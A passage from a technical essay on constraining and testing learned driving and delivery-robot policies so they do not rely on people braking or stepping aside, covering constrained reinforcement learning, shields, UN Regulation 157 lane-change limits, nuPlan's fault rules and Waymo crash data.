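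Looking only at the worst-off person has a drawback of its own, because it ignores any number of smaller losses to others. Heitzig and Potham offer something in between. They combine individual powers I into

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. With ξ at 1, if one person falls from 1 bit to none, no gain to one other person who also had 1 bit can make up for it. With ξ at 3, no gains to seven such people can. A larger group could still outweigh the loss, so a designer who thinks that no convenience to others justifies trapping someone would need a separate limit.

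All this assumes the robot can tell who is slow. A wheelchair is easy to recognise, but a bad knee or poor hearing usually isn't. Without reliable recognition, the robot has to give everyone as much time as the slowest person needs. In the example above, that means at least three seconds instead of two, which makes its trips longer and may leave it stuck in a dense crowd.

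## Setting limits on what others may be made to do

Giving everyone three seconds to get clear is a limit on what a robot may demand of people. A designer can build limits of this kind into training alongside the limit on collisions. With four of them, the problem becomes

maximise E[ Σ r ]  subject to

- E[ Σ c₁ ] ≤ κ₁  (collisions)
- E[ Σ c₂ ] ≤ κ₂  (forced braking)
- E[ Σ c₃ ] ≤ κ₃  (collisions that would have happened had nobody reacted)
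- E[ Σ c₄ ] ≤ κ₄  (delay to others)

This is the earlier constrained problem with separate limits on three more quantities. The designer no longer has to guess how many points to deduct for each second of someone's delay, because training determines that number.

### One multiplier for each limit

Each limit gets its own multiplier λᵢ, and the agent trains on the reward minus the sum of λᵢcᵢ. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts every multiplier separately:

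new λᵢ = max{ 0, λᵢ + η × (measured cost − κᵢ) }

where η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the merging car that loses 8 points by waiting is allowed to make another driver brake harder than 3 m/s² in 1 per cent of merges, and η is 1. At first λ is zero, so the car forces every merge and λ rises by 0.99 per batch. After nine batches λ is 8.91, and the car waits because forcing now loses more than waiting. λ then falls by 0.01 per batch until, some 90 batches later, it drops below 8 and the car forces its way in again. In the long run the car forces its merges in about one batch in a hundred, which matches the limit. But the designer eventually has to install one version of the policy, and in this example that version forces either every merge or none. Neural networks change more gradually than this, so the swings are usually milder. Measuring the costs of the finished policy is still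 worthwhile, because the averages from training may not describe it.

Yao and colleagues use a single multiplier, for intrusions. One critic predicts the reward still to come and another predicts the intrusions still to come. The policy update combines them as

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

where A_R and A_C are how much more reward and how much more cost an action led to than the critics predicted. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ rises. With four limits, the robot would need four cost critics and the formula would have four λ terms.

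The multipliers also help diagnose problems in training. If one stays at zero, its limit isn't changing the agent's behaviour. If one keeps climbing, training has not found a policy that meets the limit, perhaps because none exists. For example, a robot that freezes in a doorway to avoid hypothetical collisions may break the limit on delay.

### What an average lets through

All four limits apply to averages. Suppose the designer lets a car cause an average of 0.5 m/s² of braking per merge, and we compare two cars over 1,000 merges each.

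| Braking the car causes | Average | Average of the worst ten merges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² in every merge | 0.50 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 8 m/s² in 60 merges, none in the other 940 | 0.48 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

Both cars meet the limit, and the one that causes 60 emergency stops has the lower average.

One remedy is to count the merges that cause more than 3 m/s² of braking and allow, say, one in 1,000. The second car exceeds that limit sixtyfold. However, a count treats 3.1 and 8 m/s² alike, so once a merge passes the threshold, causing harder braking carries no further penalty. Another remedy is to limit the average of the worst 1 per cent of cases, called the conditional value at risk, which accounts for severity. But only one merge in 100 contributes to the estimate, so training needs many more runs.

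### A ceiling for each person

Averaging over people has the same weakness. If a robot holds up one person in a crowd of 20 for 40 seconds and delays nobody else, the average delay is two seconds. Yao and colleagues' cost records only the deepest intrusion at each time step, so a robot that crowds one person throughout a run can have the same total as one that brushes briefly past many people.

A designer can't simply give each person a multiplier, because the seventh pedestrian in one run has nothing to do with the seventh in the next. What carries over between runs is the position of being worst off, so the limit can apply to that:

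E[ max over people j of Σ cⱼ ] ≤ κ

This is still an average over runs, so a few very bad runs can go unnoticed unless the designer also counts how often anyone exceeds a ceiling.

Limits can also be set for separate groups. In the earlier example, a robot met its overall limit while hitting slower people in 10 per cent of its encounters with them. If slower people have their own limit of 0.5 per cent, their multiplier rises until the robot changes its behaviour. But slower people make up only 2 per cent of the population, so a batch of 1,000 encounters includes only about 20 with them. The robot has a 12 per cent chance of hitting none of them, in which case the multiplier falls when it should rise. In simulation, the designer can easily fix this by making half of the simulated people slow and still recording each group's rate separately.

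Small burdens can also add up for the same person. A hospital robot that delays a nurse for five seconds, 40 times a shift, never breaks a limit of ten seconds per delay. To keep the nurse's total delay under a limit, the robot needs that total as part of its state, because otherwise it cannot distinguish the first delay from the fortieth. In a real hospital, it would then have to recognise the nurse, and some staff may dislike that more than waiting.

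### Blocking single actions

The overseer that Saxena and colleagues suggested for their merging car is a shield, a program that replaces any action that breaks a rule. A shield that blocks any merge requiring more than 3 m/s² of braking stops the 18-metre merge, however much reward the car expects from it.

Many shields use a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the situation is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The shield keeps h from shrinking faster than γh per second, where γ is a constant, so the closer the danger, the more slowly the agent may approach it. Yao and colleagues compare this limit on how fast the safety margin changes at each moment with their own constraint, which limits the total intrusion over a run and so provides safety only on average.

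Suppose h is the distance between a robot and a pedestrian minus one metre, and γ is 1 per second. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and the pedestrian walks straight at it at 1.3, so the gap closes at 2.3. When they are four metres apart, the rule allows a closing speed of up to 3 metres per second, so the shield doesn't change the robot's speed. At three metres the limit is 2, and the shield slows the robot to 0.7. At two metres the limit is 1, which is less than the pedestrian's own speed, so the robot has to back away at 0.3.

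A shield relies on a model of what the other person will do, so errors in the model can lead to errors in the shield. It also checks one action at a time, so it would allow every one of the nurse's 40 delays. And an agent that trains with a shield may come to depend on it. If the shield turns each pushy move into an acceptable one and the agent receives no penalty, training does not discourage the agent from proposing pushy moves. A small penalty for each intervention helps, as does recording how often the shield intervenes. It makes sense to use the shield for severe single acts and constraints for burdens that add up.

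### A legal limit on forced braking

For forced braking on motorways, the designer does not have to invent a number. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A system that changes lanes must "aim not to make an approaching vehicle in the target lane decelerate", particularly when the change isn't urgent. Where traffic makes it necessary, and no more specific traffic rule applies, three numbers govern a regular lane change:

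- The approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3.0 m/s².
- Its braking is assumed to start 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, provided the automated car detected the vehicle's full width for at least 1.0 second while moving sideways beforehand. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds.
- The distance between the two must never be less than the automated car travels in 1.0 second.

The manoeuvre begins when a front tyre crosses the lane marking. The delay is presumably shorter because the other driver has already had one second to see the car drifting over.

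For a car that holds its speed, the smallest permitted gap is therefore

closing speed × delay + closing speed² / (2 × 3.0) + own speed × 1.0

In the motorway merge, the car travels at 20 metres per second and the driver behind at 28. The gap between them has to be 34 metres with the shorter delay and 42 metres with the longer one. The table shows the braking needed to keep that gap.

| Gap at the start | Braking needed, 0.4 s delay | Braking needed, 1.4 s delay |
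|---|---|---|
| 18 m | not possible | not possible |
| 34 m | 3.0 m/s² | 11.4 m/s² |
| 42 m | 1.7 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 72 m | 0.7 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |

Under the regulation, the merge in the original example fails before anyone brakes, because the cars are 18 metres apart and the minimum is 20. The example's 3.2 m/s² is only slightly over the legal limit of 3.0 m/s², but it was calculated with a one-second reaction and a gap allowed to shrink to nothing. A designer who copied only the 3.0 m/s² limit and the 0.4-second delay, and left out the minimum distance, would calculate that the driver needs to brake at 2.2 m/s², and would approve the merge.

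The minimum distance also gives an inattentive driver more time to react. With a gap of 34 metres, a driver who can brake at 8 m/s² avoids a crash by reacting within 3.75 seconds, compared with 1.75 seconds at 18 metres. The minimum also rules out close cut-ins at equal speeds, which a constant-velocity check misses. If the vehicle behind is no faster, the regulation requires a gap of at least the distance that vehicle travels in 1.0 second, which is 28 metres at 28 metres per second.

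If the system detects no approaching vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond its sensors' range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. At 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130, a car's sensors must therefore reach about 81 metres behind it before it may change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists a 2025 proposal to restrict regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

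The limits loosen when the car has a stronger reason to move. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over after a failure, the system only has to aim to stay within its limits, and the braking limit rises to 3.7 m/s². The delay can be zero if the indicator has been on for three seconds and the car has been moving sideways for one, with the other vehicle in view. The distance can fall to half a second's travel if the car is heading for a slower lane or the hard shoulder. Under these looser limits, the 18-metre merge fails by only 65 centimetres. A designer can likewise let the ceiling depend on urgency, provided the agent does not decide what counts as urgent.

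When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation also holds the automated car to a standard based on braking at 6 m/s², twice what the car may impose on others. If the other vehicle is slower and the car is closing on it at 8 metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the gap is more than about 8 metres, as long as the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for 0.72 seconds.

UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, applies much the same test to systems that change lanes at the driver's command, with figures of 3 m/s², 0.4 seconds and one second. It calls a situation "critical" if the approaching vehicle would have to brake harder than 3 m/s². According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), regulators have since adopted a tolerance factor for this test.

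### The 2026 rules set no number

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two texts, a global technical regulation and a UN regulation. The UN regulation is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries concerned have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

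Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the central standard is for a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley quotes the draft technical regulation's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The collision requirement alone would not rule out a forced merge that ends in hard braking but no collision.

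The UN regulation also covers unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on when disruption becomes unreasonable. The proposed wording would allow normal interaction even if other road users have to adapt their speed, as they do when a car joins from an on-ramp or slows for a traffic light. This is reasonable and matches the distinction between ordinary yielding and coercion. But the wording doesn't specify how much braking is normal at an on-ramp, and "unreasonable" cannot serve as κ.

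That omission is deliberate. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer that wants to show its car doesn't disrupt traffic will have to choose and defend its own numbers. Regulation 157 is an obvious source, at least for motorways.

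### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Regulation 157's calculation for the worked merge assumes that the car keeps its speed after moving over. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume that the car in front might brake hard at any moment. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, defines the safe distance between two cars in a lane as

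vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the car in front and ρ the response time. The car behind might accelerate at up to a while responding, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. A car that cuts in at less than the safe distance is responsible for what follows.

The paper leaves the constants to regulation, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose that in the motorway merge ρ is one second, the driver behind does not accelerate, and B is 8 m/s².

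| Braking assumed of the driver behind (b) | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 101 m |
| 6 m/s² | 68 m |
| 8 m/s² | 52 m |

The 72-metre merge, which needs barely any braking if all goes well, is reckless in the top row and acceptable in the other two. The value of b is an assumption about how hard drivers can brake, and it also determines how hard the car may make them brake. A company that assumes everyone can brake at 8 m/s² lets its cars merge into gaps where the driver behind would have to brake that hard if something went wrong ahead.

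One of the model's rules is that right of way is given, not taken. A car with priority must still avoid a collision, if it can, when someone fails to yield, so an agent can't treat a stop line as a guarantee that the other driver will stop. The rule does not limit how much an agent may inconvenience people who do yield, and the model does not measure delay or blocked doorways.

### Learning how people divide the avoiding

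Responsibility-sensitive safety assigns responsibility by rule. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead learn from recorded driving how people share responsibility for safety, and build those shares into a control barrier function. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) takes a similar approach and defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired behavior so that others stay safe.

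In the earlier example, the robot and the pedestrian were three metres apart and had to reduce their closing speed by 0.3 metres per second. The shield applied the whole reduction to the robot. With equal shares, the robot would slow to 0.85 metres per second and the pedestrian to 1.15. If recordings of similar meetings show one party slowing by 0.1 metres per second and the other by 0.2, the learned shares are one third and two thirds.

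This could be useful in crowds, where no right-of-way rule determines who should yield. A designer could require the robot to do at least half of the avoiding on average, or at least as much as a person in its place usually does. But the method has to infer what each party would have done otherwise, which nobody observes. The shares also describe what people do, which may not be fair. If pedestrians in the recordings always jump out of the way of cars, the method will learn that pedestrians are responsible for avoiding cars. Nor does a share measure how much avoiding is needed in total, so even half could be a lot to ask of someone if avoiding a collision takes a violent swerve.

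### Pavements

Regulation 157 excludes roads that pedestrians may use, and there are few comparable numerical limits for pavements. The margins researchers have chosen for their robots are distances, so they don't limit what a person has to do to maintain them.

A designer could borrow the form of the lane-change rule. Suppose a robot may not enter a walker's path if the walker would have to slow by more than 0.5 m/s², starting 1.5 seconds later, to stop a metre short of it. For someone walking at 1.3 metres per second, that works out at

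1.3 × 1.5 + 1.3² / (2 × 0.5) + 1 = 4.6 metres

The three figures are only illustrative. Setting them properly would require measuring how quickly people, including those with walking frames, prams and phones, notice a robot and how sharply they are willing to slow down.

### Training to a legal limit

The main advantage of the UN thresholds is that an outsider can check whether they were met. Given the positions and speeds at the start of a lane change, anyone can calculate whether it was permitted, without seeing the policy or its reward. The calculation also uses the braking that would be needed rather than the braking that took place, so it doesn't favour cutting in on inattentive drivers.

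The disadvantage is that a trained agent tends to use the full limit. When Yao and colleagues varied their limit on intrusions, the average level of intrusion settled close to the limit each time. A car trained under the 3.0 m/s² rule would probably learn to take 34-metre gaps, since a larger gap brings no extra reward. If the designer codes only the number, the car's training omits the regulation's instruction to aim not to make anyone brake.

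A car that merges right at the limit also has no margin for error. If the driver behind is travelling at 29 metres per second and the car's sensors report 28, a 34-metre gap requires that driver to brake at 3.9 m/s². A car trained to a limit of 2 m/s² waits for a 39-metre gap, and the same error raises the required braking only to 2.6 m/s². So it makes sense to train to a stricter limit than the legal one, keep a shield at 3.0 m/s² for single merges, and put a separate, much lower ceiling on the average.

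These limits must be consistent with one another. A 34-metre gap closes in 4.25 seconds at 8 metres per second, so a counterfactual check with a five-second horizon counts a legal merge as a collision. If the designer allows only one such collision in 1,000 merges, the car will reject gaps that the regulation permits, and on a busy motorway it may never merge.

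## Testing whether a trained agent depends on people yielding

A policy that met every limit in training did so only on average, and among simulated people whose habits it may have learned. A separate test of the finished policy is needed to find out whether it depends on people yielding. A sensible order is to run it among simulated people who react to it, replace a growing share of them with simulated people who don't, rerun the same scenes without the agent, and only then involve real people.

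### What to record

The developer starts by testing with people who react to the agent, because people who ignore it never brake or step aside. For each person near the agent, the developer should record the hardest braking, the extra distance, the time lost and any collision. The developer should also record how often and how quickly the agent reaches its destination, since an agent that hardly moves would otherwise do well.

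Standard metrics capture little of how much people yield to a robot. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends 19 metrics for robots that move among people. Only one of them, aggregated time, measures how others fare, by recording how long a chosen group takes to reach its goals. Three more measure how close the robot comes to people, and the acceleration and jerk metrics measure the robot's own motion. A robot could score well on nearly all 19 while everyone around it stepped aside.

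Francis and colleagues also recommend reporting distributions, not just averages. A distribution would show the 60 emergency stops that the car in the earlier example caused in 1,000 merges while keeping its average braking below the limit.

Cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) often brake much harder than necessary, so it helps to also record the braking that a driver with a normal reaction time would have needed. In the 18-metre merge, that is 3.2 m/s², regardless of how hard the simulated driver braked.

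### What a clean record proves

If the true collision rate is p, the chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 250 runs, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.2 per cent, or one run in 84. So 250 runs without a collision rule out only rates higher than this, at 95 per cent confidence. When there are no collisions in n runs, the upper limit is approximately 3 / n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a collision, or about 4,700 if one collision occurs.

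The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of use. It also applies only to the policy tested. Retraining with a different random seed can produce a policy that behaves differently, so the developer should test policies trained with several seeds.

A robot is more likely to finish a test without a collision if the people around it are alert. Suppose it creates a conflict in 40 per cent of runs, and people fail to prevent a collision in one conflict out of 200. It then collides in 0.2 per cent of runs and has a 61 per cent chance of finishing 250 runs without a collision. If the same people stopped reacting, it would collide about 100 times in those 250 runs. A few hundred runs are therefore enough to detect dependence on yielding only if some of them include people who don't yield.

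### Replacing people with ones who do not react

Suppose that each run contains at most one conflict and that a share s of people never react to the agent. The collision rate is then

q × ( s + (1 − s) × f )

where q is how often the agent creates a conflict and f is how often people who do react fail to resolve one. Plotted against s, this is a straight line that rises from qf to q. If f is small, the slope is almost exactly q.

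The table compares a pushy robot that creates a conflict in 50 per cent of runs with a careful one that does so in 3 per cent. When people react, they fail to resolve 2 per cent of conflicts. These figures are close to the earlier estimates for Yao and colleagues' two groups of robots.

| Share who do not react | Collisions, pushy robot | Collisions, careful robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
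| 5% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 50% | 3% |

In a dense crowd, the collision rate rises quickly as the share of people who don't react grows, then levels off, because one run can contain several conflicts. If a robot creates three conflicts per run and everyone else is perfectly alert, it collides in 27 per cent of runs when a tenth of people don't react and in 88 per cent when half don't. Low shares are therefore the most informative, so it makes sense to test 5, 10 and 20 per cent as well as 100.

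The people who ignore the agent should still avoid one another, or the test will measure a different kind of crowd. The developer should choose them at random and keep everyone's starting points and goals the same when changing the share of people who ignore the agent.

Some of the collisions will happen because a person walks into a robot that has nowhere to go. Running a cautious planner through the same scenes gives a rough idea of how many. Another option is to sort collisions by who was moving, as *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (Gaydashenko, Kudenko and Shpilman, 2020) does. Its simulated robots ran through 1,000 episodes among replayed pedestrians from Grand Central Station in New York. The first robot below planned its route using a neural network's forecasts, and the other two used reinforcement learning.

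| Robot | Collisions while both moved | Collisions while the robot stood still |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner with forecasts | 25 | 0 |
| SA-CADRL | 8 | 183 |
| Grid-SA-CADRL | 3 | 51 |

Gaydashenko and colleagues exclude collisions with a stationary robot, arguing that real pedestrians are unlikely to walk into one and that the robot would not be at fault if they did. The learned robots are clearly better when those collisions are excluded, but the route planner has the fewest collisions in total, with 25 against 54 and 191.

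They are probably right about blame. But a pedestrian who doesn't walk into a stationary robot has to go round it, so the 183 collisions are also a rough count of the times SA-CADRL stopped in someone's way. The count is rough because the test placed everyone on a grid and treated SA-CADRL as stationary whenever it stayed within one square for a time step, so it may have been moving slowly in some of the 183 collisions.

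### Running the scene without the agent

The agent does not cause all of the recorded braking and delay. To isolate its effect, the developer reruns each scene without the agent and compares each person's journey in the two runs.

Comparing matched runs also requires far fewer simulations. Suppose travel times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, but the difference between matched runs has a standard deviation of only 1 second. Measuring the average delay to within 0.2 seconds then takes about 100 matched pairs, compared with about 6,900 unmatched runs of each kind.

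Runs with and without the agent are hard to match. If all the simulated people draw from one sequence of random numbers, removing the agent can change the numbers everyone else receives. Giving each person a separate sequence prevents this, but small differences still grow in a crowd. The developer can measure the remaining noise by running a scene twice without the agent and moving one pedestrian's starting point by a millimetre the second time. If people's arrival times typically change by 0.3 seconds, a delay of that size isn't evidence that the agent got in anyone's way.

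In a test built from a recorded drive, the agent takes the place of a human driver. If the other traffic reacts to the agent, the developer can compare how much braking the agent causes with how much the human driver caused. This shows whether the agent is pushier than the human driver, but not how much braking either should cause.

### Reading the results together

| Collisions as fewer people react | Burden on people who react | Likely explanation |
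|---|---|---|
| Stay flat | Low | The agent does its own avoiding, or barely moves |
| Stay flat | High | The agent pushes, but backs off from people who don't yield |
| Rise steeply | Low | People prevent collisions with small adjustments |
| Rise steeply | High | The agent forces its way through |

A car that probes every gap, or a robot that recognises attentive people and heads for them, would place a high burden on people while its collision rate stayed flat as more of them were inattentive. Training with more inattentive people won't change this, because the agent already avoids hitting them. Training needs to include a penalty for the effort the agent demands of people, or a limit on how much braking and delay it causes them.

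A steep rise in collisions with a low burden is easier to overlook, because the people in the reactive test don't seem inconvenienced. The 72-metre merge is an example, though it is reasonable on a motorway, since hardly any driver looks away for the nine seconds it would take to hit the car. A delivery robot that relies on every pedestrian shifting half a step is harder to defend, because people looking at their phones may not move. Whether the behaviour is acceptable depends on how many real people fail to react in time and how badly a collision would hurt them. If the risk is too high, a counterfactual collision cost addresses it directly.

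When collisions rise steeply and the burden is high, the agent needs both a counterfactual collision cost and an effort cost.

### Reactive and non-reactive traffic in driving benchmarks

The main planning benchmarks for cars already offer both reactive and non-reactive traffic. *NuPlan* (2021) defines two tasks in which the planner's decisions move the car. Everyone else follows their recorded path in the non-reactive task, while a model drives the other vehicles in the reactive one. The nuPlan competition rules (2023) specify the Intelligent Driver Model for those vehicles and keep pedestrians on their recorded paths in both tasks, so the benchmark can't measure how often a car makes pedestrians stop.

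According to *nuPlan-R*, Waymax and CARLA also have rule-based traffic that reacts, while NAVSIM and Bench2Drive have traffic that doesn't.

nuPlan tests planners in both non-reactive and reactive traffic, and a lower score in non-reactive traffic could indicate that a planner depends on other drivers yielding. *CaRL* (2025), which trains a planner by reinforcement learning, reports scores of 91.3 out of 100 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, over 1,118 simulations. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers, scored 90 and 83. Neither planner scored lower in non-reactive traffic, but nuPlan's scoring rules make it unsafe to conclude that neither depends on other drivers yielding.

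### When a crash does not count

A nuPlan score falls to zero if the tested car has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. nuPlan assigns fault based on the positions and movements at the moment of contact.

| Collision | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The car hits something stationary | Yes |
| The car's front hits a moving road user | Yes |
| A moving road user and the car hit side-on while the car is partly out of its lane | Yes |
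| The same, while the car is fully in one lane | No |
| A moving road user hits the car from behind | No |
| A road user hits the car while it is stopped | No |

The exemptions are justified because replayed cars can't brake. *NuPlan* notes that most interventions in this kind of simulation happen because the other traffic doesn't react. A careful planner that drives 1 metre per second slower than the recorded driver falls 15 metres behind over a 15-second test. A replayed car that was following 10 metres back will drive into it, which isn't the planner's fault.

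However, the same exemption covers the forced merge. If the car makes the 18-metre merge in the reactive task, the driver behind brakes and there is no collision. In the non-reactive task, the replayed car hits the merging car from behind after 2.25 seconds, but nuPlan doesn't count the collision. The merge loses no collision points in either task, so the two scores can match even when the planner depends entirely on other drivers braking.

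The other parts of the score don't make up for this. The time-to-collision check covers vehicles in front, crossing traffic and, in some cases, vehicles alongside, but not vehicles behind. Even if it did, a time of 2.25 seconds would pass, because the minimum is 0.95 seconds. The comfort score fails a car that brakes harder than 4.05 m/s², but it applies only to the tested car, so the planner loses no points if the driver behind has to brake at 6.4 m/s². The planner can lose points by waiting for a larger gap, because the score compares the car's progress with the recorded driver's.

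The exemption also weakens the earlier evidence from *DriveZero*, whose policy scored well on nuPlan whether or not the traffic reacted. Rear-end crashes after a cut-in would not have lowered either score, so although the policy may well drive considerately, these scores can't confirm it.

The exemption for a stopped car leaves a similar gap, because a car that pulls out across a lane and stops there isn't considered at fault when someone hits it.

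A developer can keep the exemption for ordinary rear-end crashes and still count those caused by cut-ins. The simulator records when the car entered the lane and how far away the vehicle behind was. If the gap at that moment was shorter than UN Regulation 157 would require, the crash should count against the car. The 18-metre merge would then count, but a car hit from behind after following its lane for ten seconds would still be exempt. Publishing the number of excluded crashes would be a useful first step, since it requires no new rule.

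### More realistic traffic

*nuPlan-R* uses learned traffic in which only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react, while the rest follow their recordings to save computation. On the harder of its two test sets, replacing IDM cars with this traffic changes the planners' ranking considerably.

| Driver | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |
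| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |

The rule-based planner scores about 6 points above the human drive among IDM cars, but more than 18 points below it in learned traffic. *nuPlan-R* suggests that rule-based planners may have benefited from the simple behaviour of IDM cars. This is plausible, since PDM-Closed itself uses the IDM.

But the recorded drive can't react to anyone. It scores low among IDM cars mostly because those cars ended up where the real ones had not been. The learned vehicles move more like the recorded ones, which raises the scores of both the recorded drive and planners that imitate human drivers. The reordering shows that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of simulated drivers, but it doesn't show which planner makes others brake most.

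*nuPlan-R* also adds two measures, the share of tests with a score above zero and the share in which every main component of the score exceeds 0.5. Both use only the tested car's own results, so they still don't penalize a planner for making others brake.

### Tests with real people

Real people can also hide a robot's faults. Francis and colleagues report that, according to researchers at a 2022 symposium, robots with a good safety record around their development team had repeatedly collided with visitors. The team had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way. The report is anecdotal, but it describes offloading outside a simulator and is a reason not to rely on colleagues as test subjects.

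*A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that other laboratories can repeat. A robot and a person meet in five situations: head-on, at a crossing where the robot should wait, at a crossing where the person waves it through, at a narrow doorway and at a blind corner. After each run, the person rates four or five statements from 1 to 5. The statements for the blind corner include "I had to move around the robot", which directly measures the burden on the person.

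The main trial had 100 runs, ten of each situation in each of two places. A separate comparison tested two policies in 20 head-on runs each. The average rating was 2.2 for a conventional controller and 4.3 for one that had also learned from 300 demonstrations. Agreement that the robot had obstructed the person's path fell from 4.3 with the conventional controller to 1.7 with the other.

Asking participants straight away can reveal problems that observers miss. In one run at the blind corner, the robot briefly drove onto the participant's foot. Pirk and colleagues remark that an onlooker would hardly have noticed, but the participant's ratings were clearly negative.

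The protocol doesn't measure how far participants moved, though, and the ratings don't replace that measurement. Cameras that track everyone's position would provide it, and repeating the walk with no robot present would provide the baseline. Participants in the head-on test also knew that the robot was supposed to yield, so they may have held their course longer than a stranger would.

Establishing a low collision rate through tests with people takes many hours. Each run takes 15 to 45 seconds, plus 20 to 40 for the questions, so the 3,000 collision-free runs needed to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take between 29 and 71 hours. A hundred runs without a collision rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. Tests with people can still give a fair idea of how far people step aside and whether they mind.

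To keep people safe in such trials, Francis and colleagues recommend filtering out bad policies in simulation, then using a safety layer that blocks dangerous actions or a person ready to stop the robot. They also ask for informed consent. For this test, the developer needs to record every intervention, because a robot does not pass if it avoids hitting people only when its operator stops it.

The developer also cannot ask volunteers to ignore a robot that is heading for them, but a mannequin on a moving base can stand in for a person who never looks up. Volunteers can then walk normally in separate runs, ideally including people who use walking frames or push prams and people who have never met the robot. Some volunteers should return for several visits, because people behave differently around a robot as they get used to it. If collisions fall over those visits while people give the robot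 increasing room, the volunteers have learned to avoid it and the robot is no safer than before.

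## What records of deployed cars and robots show

Public records of driverless cars and delivery robots cover most collisions but very few of the times people get out of the way. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, about any contact that causes damage or injury. They don't have to report when another driver avoids a collision by braking hard. Cities take complaints about delivery robots, but a person who steps off the kerb to let one past has little reason to complain.

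The public also can't tell how companies trained these machines. None of the companies mentions reinforcement learning in the explanations below. The cases can show that other people sometimes act to avoid a collision, but not that a policy learned to rely on them to do so.

### Waymo's crash record

The most detailed record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

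| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95 per cent less common, with about three instead of 58.

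Waymo's crash figures come from its reports to NHTSA and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This correction does not explain Waymo's lower injury rate, since the serious-injury figures are not corrected this way and show an even larger reduction. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

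Waymos would be unlikely to have this record if they relied on pedestrians to jump clear. If they created conflicts with pedestrians as often as human drivers do, pedestrians would have to fail to get out of the way only about one-thirteenth as often around a Waymo to produce 7 injury crashes instead of 93. People may watch driverless cars more closely, but probably not closely enough to explain that difference.

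The injury figures are less informative about bluffing. A car that keeps rolling towards a crosswalk and brakes hard only if the pedestrian keeps walking will injure very few people, but it will make hesitant pedestrians wait every time.

Something like this may have happened to Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* journalist who tried to cross his street in San Francisco at a marked crosswalk. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop for him. None of them hit him, according to the extracts on Slashdot, so these encounters would not appear in a crash count. Waymo acknowledged that it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians. Human drivers often fail to stop at crosswalks too, so the test does not show that Waymos are worse.

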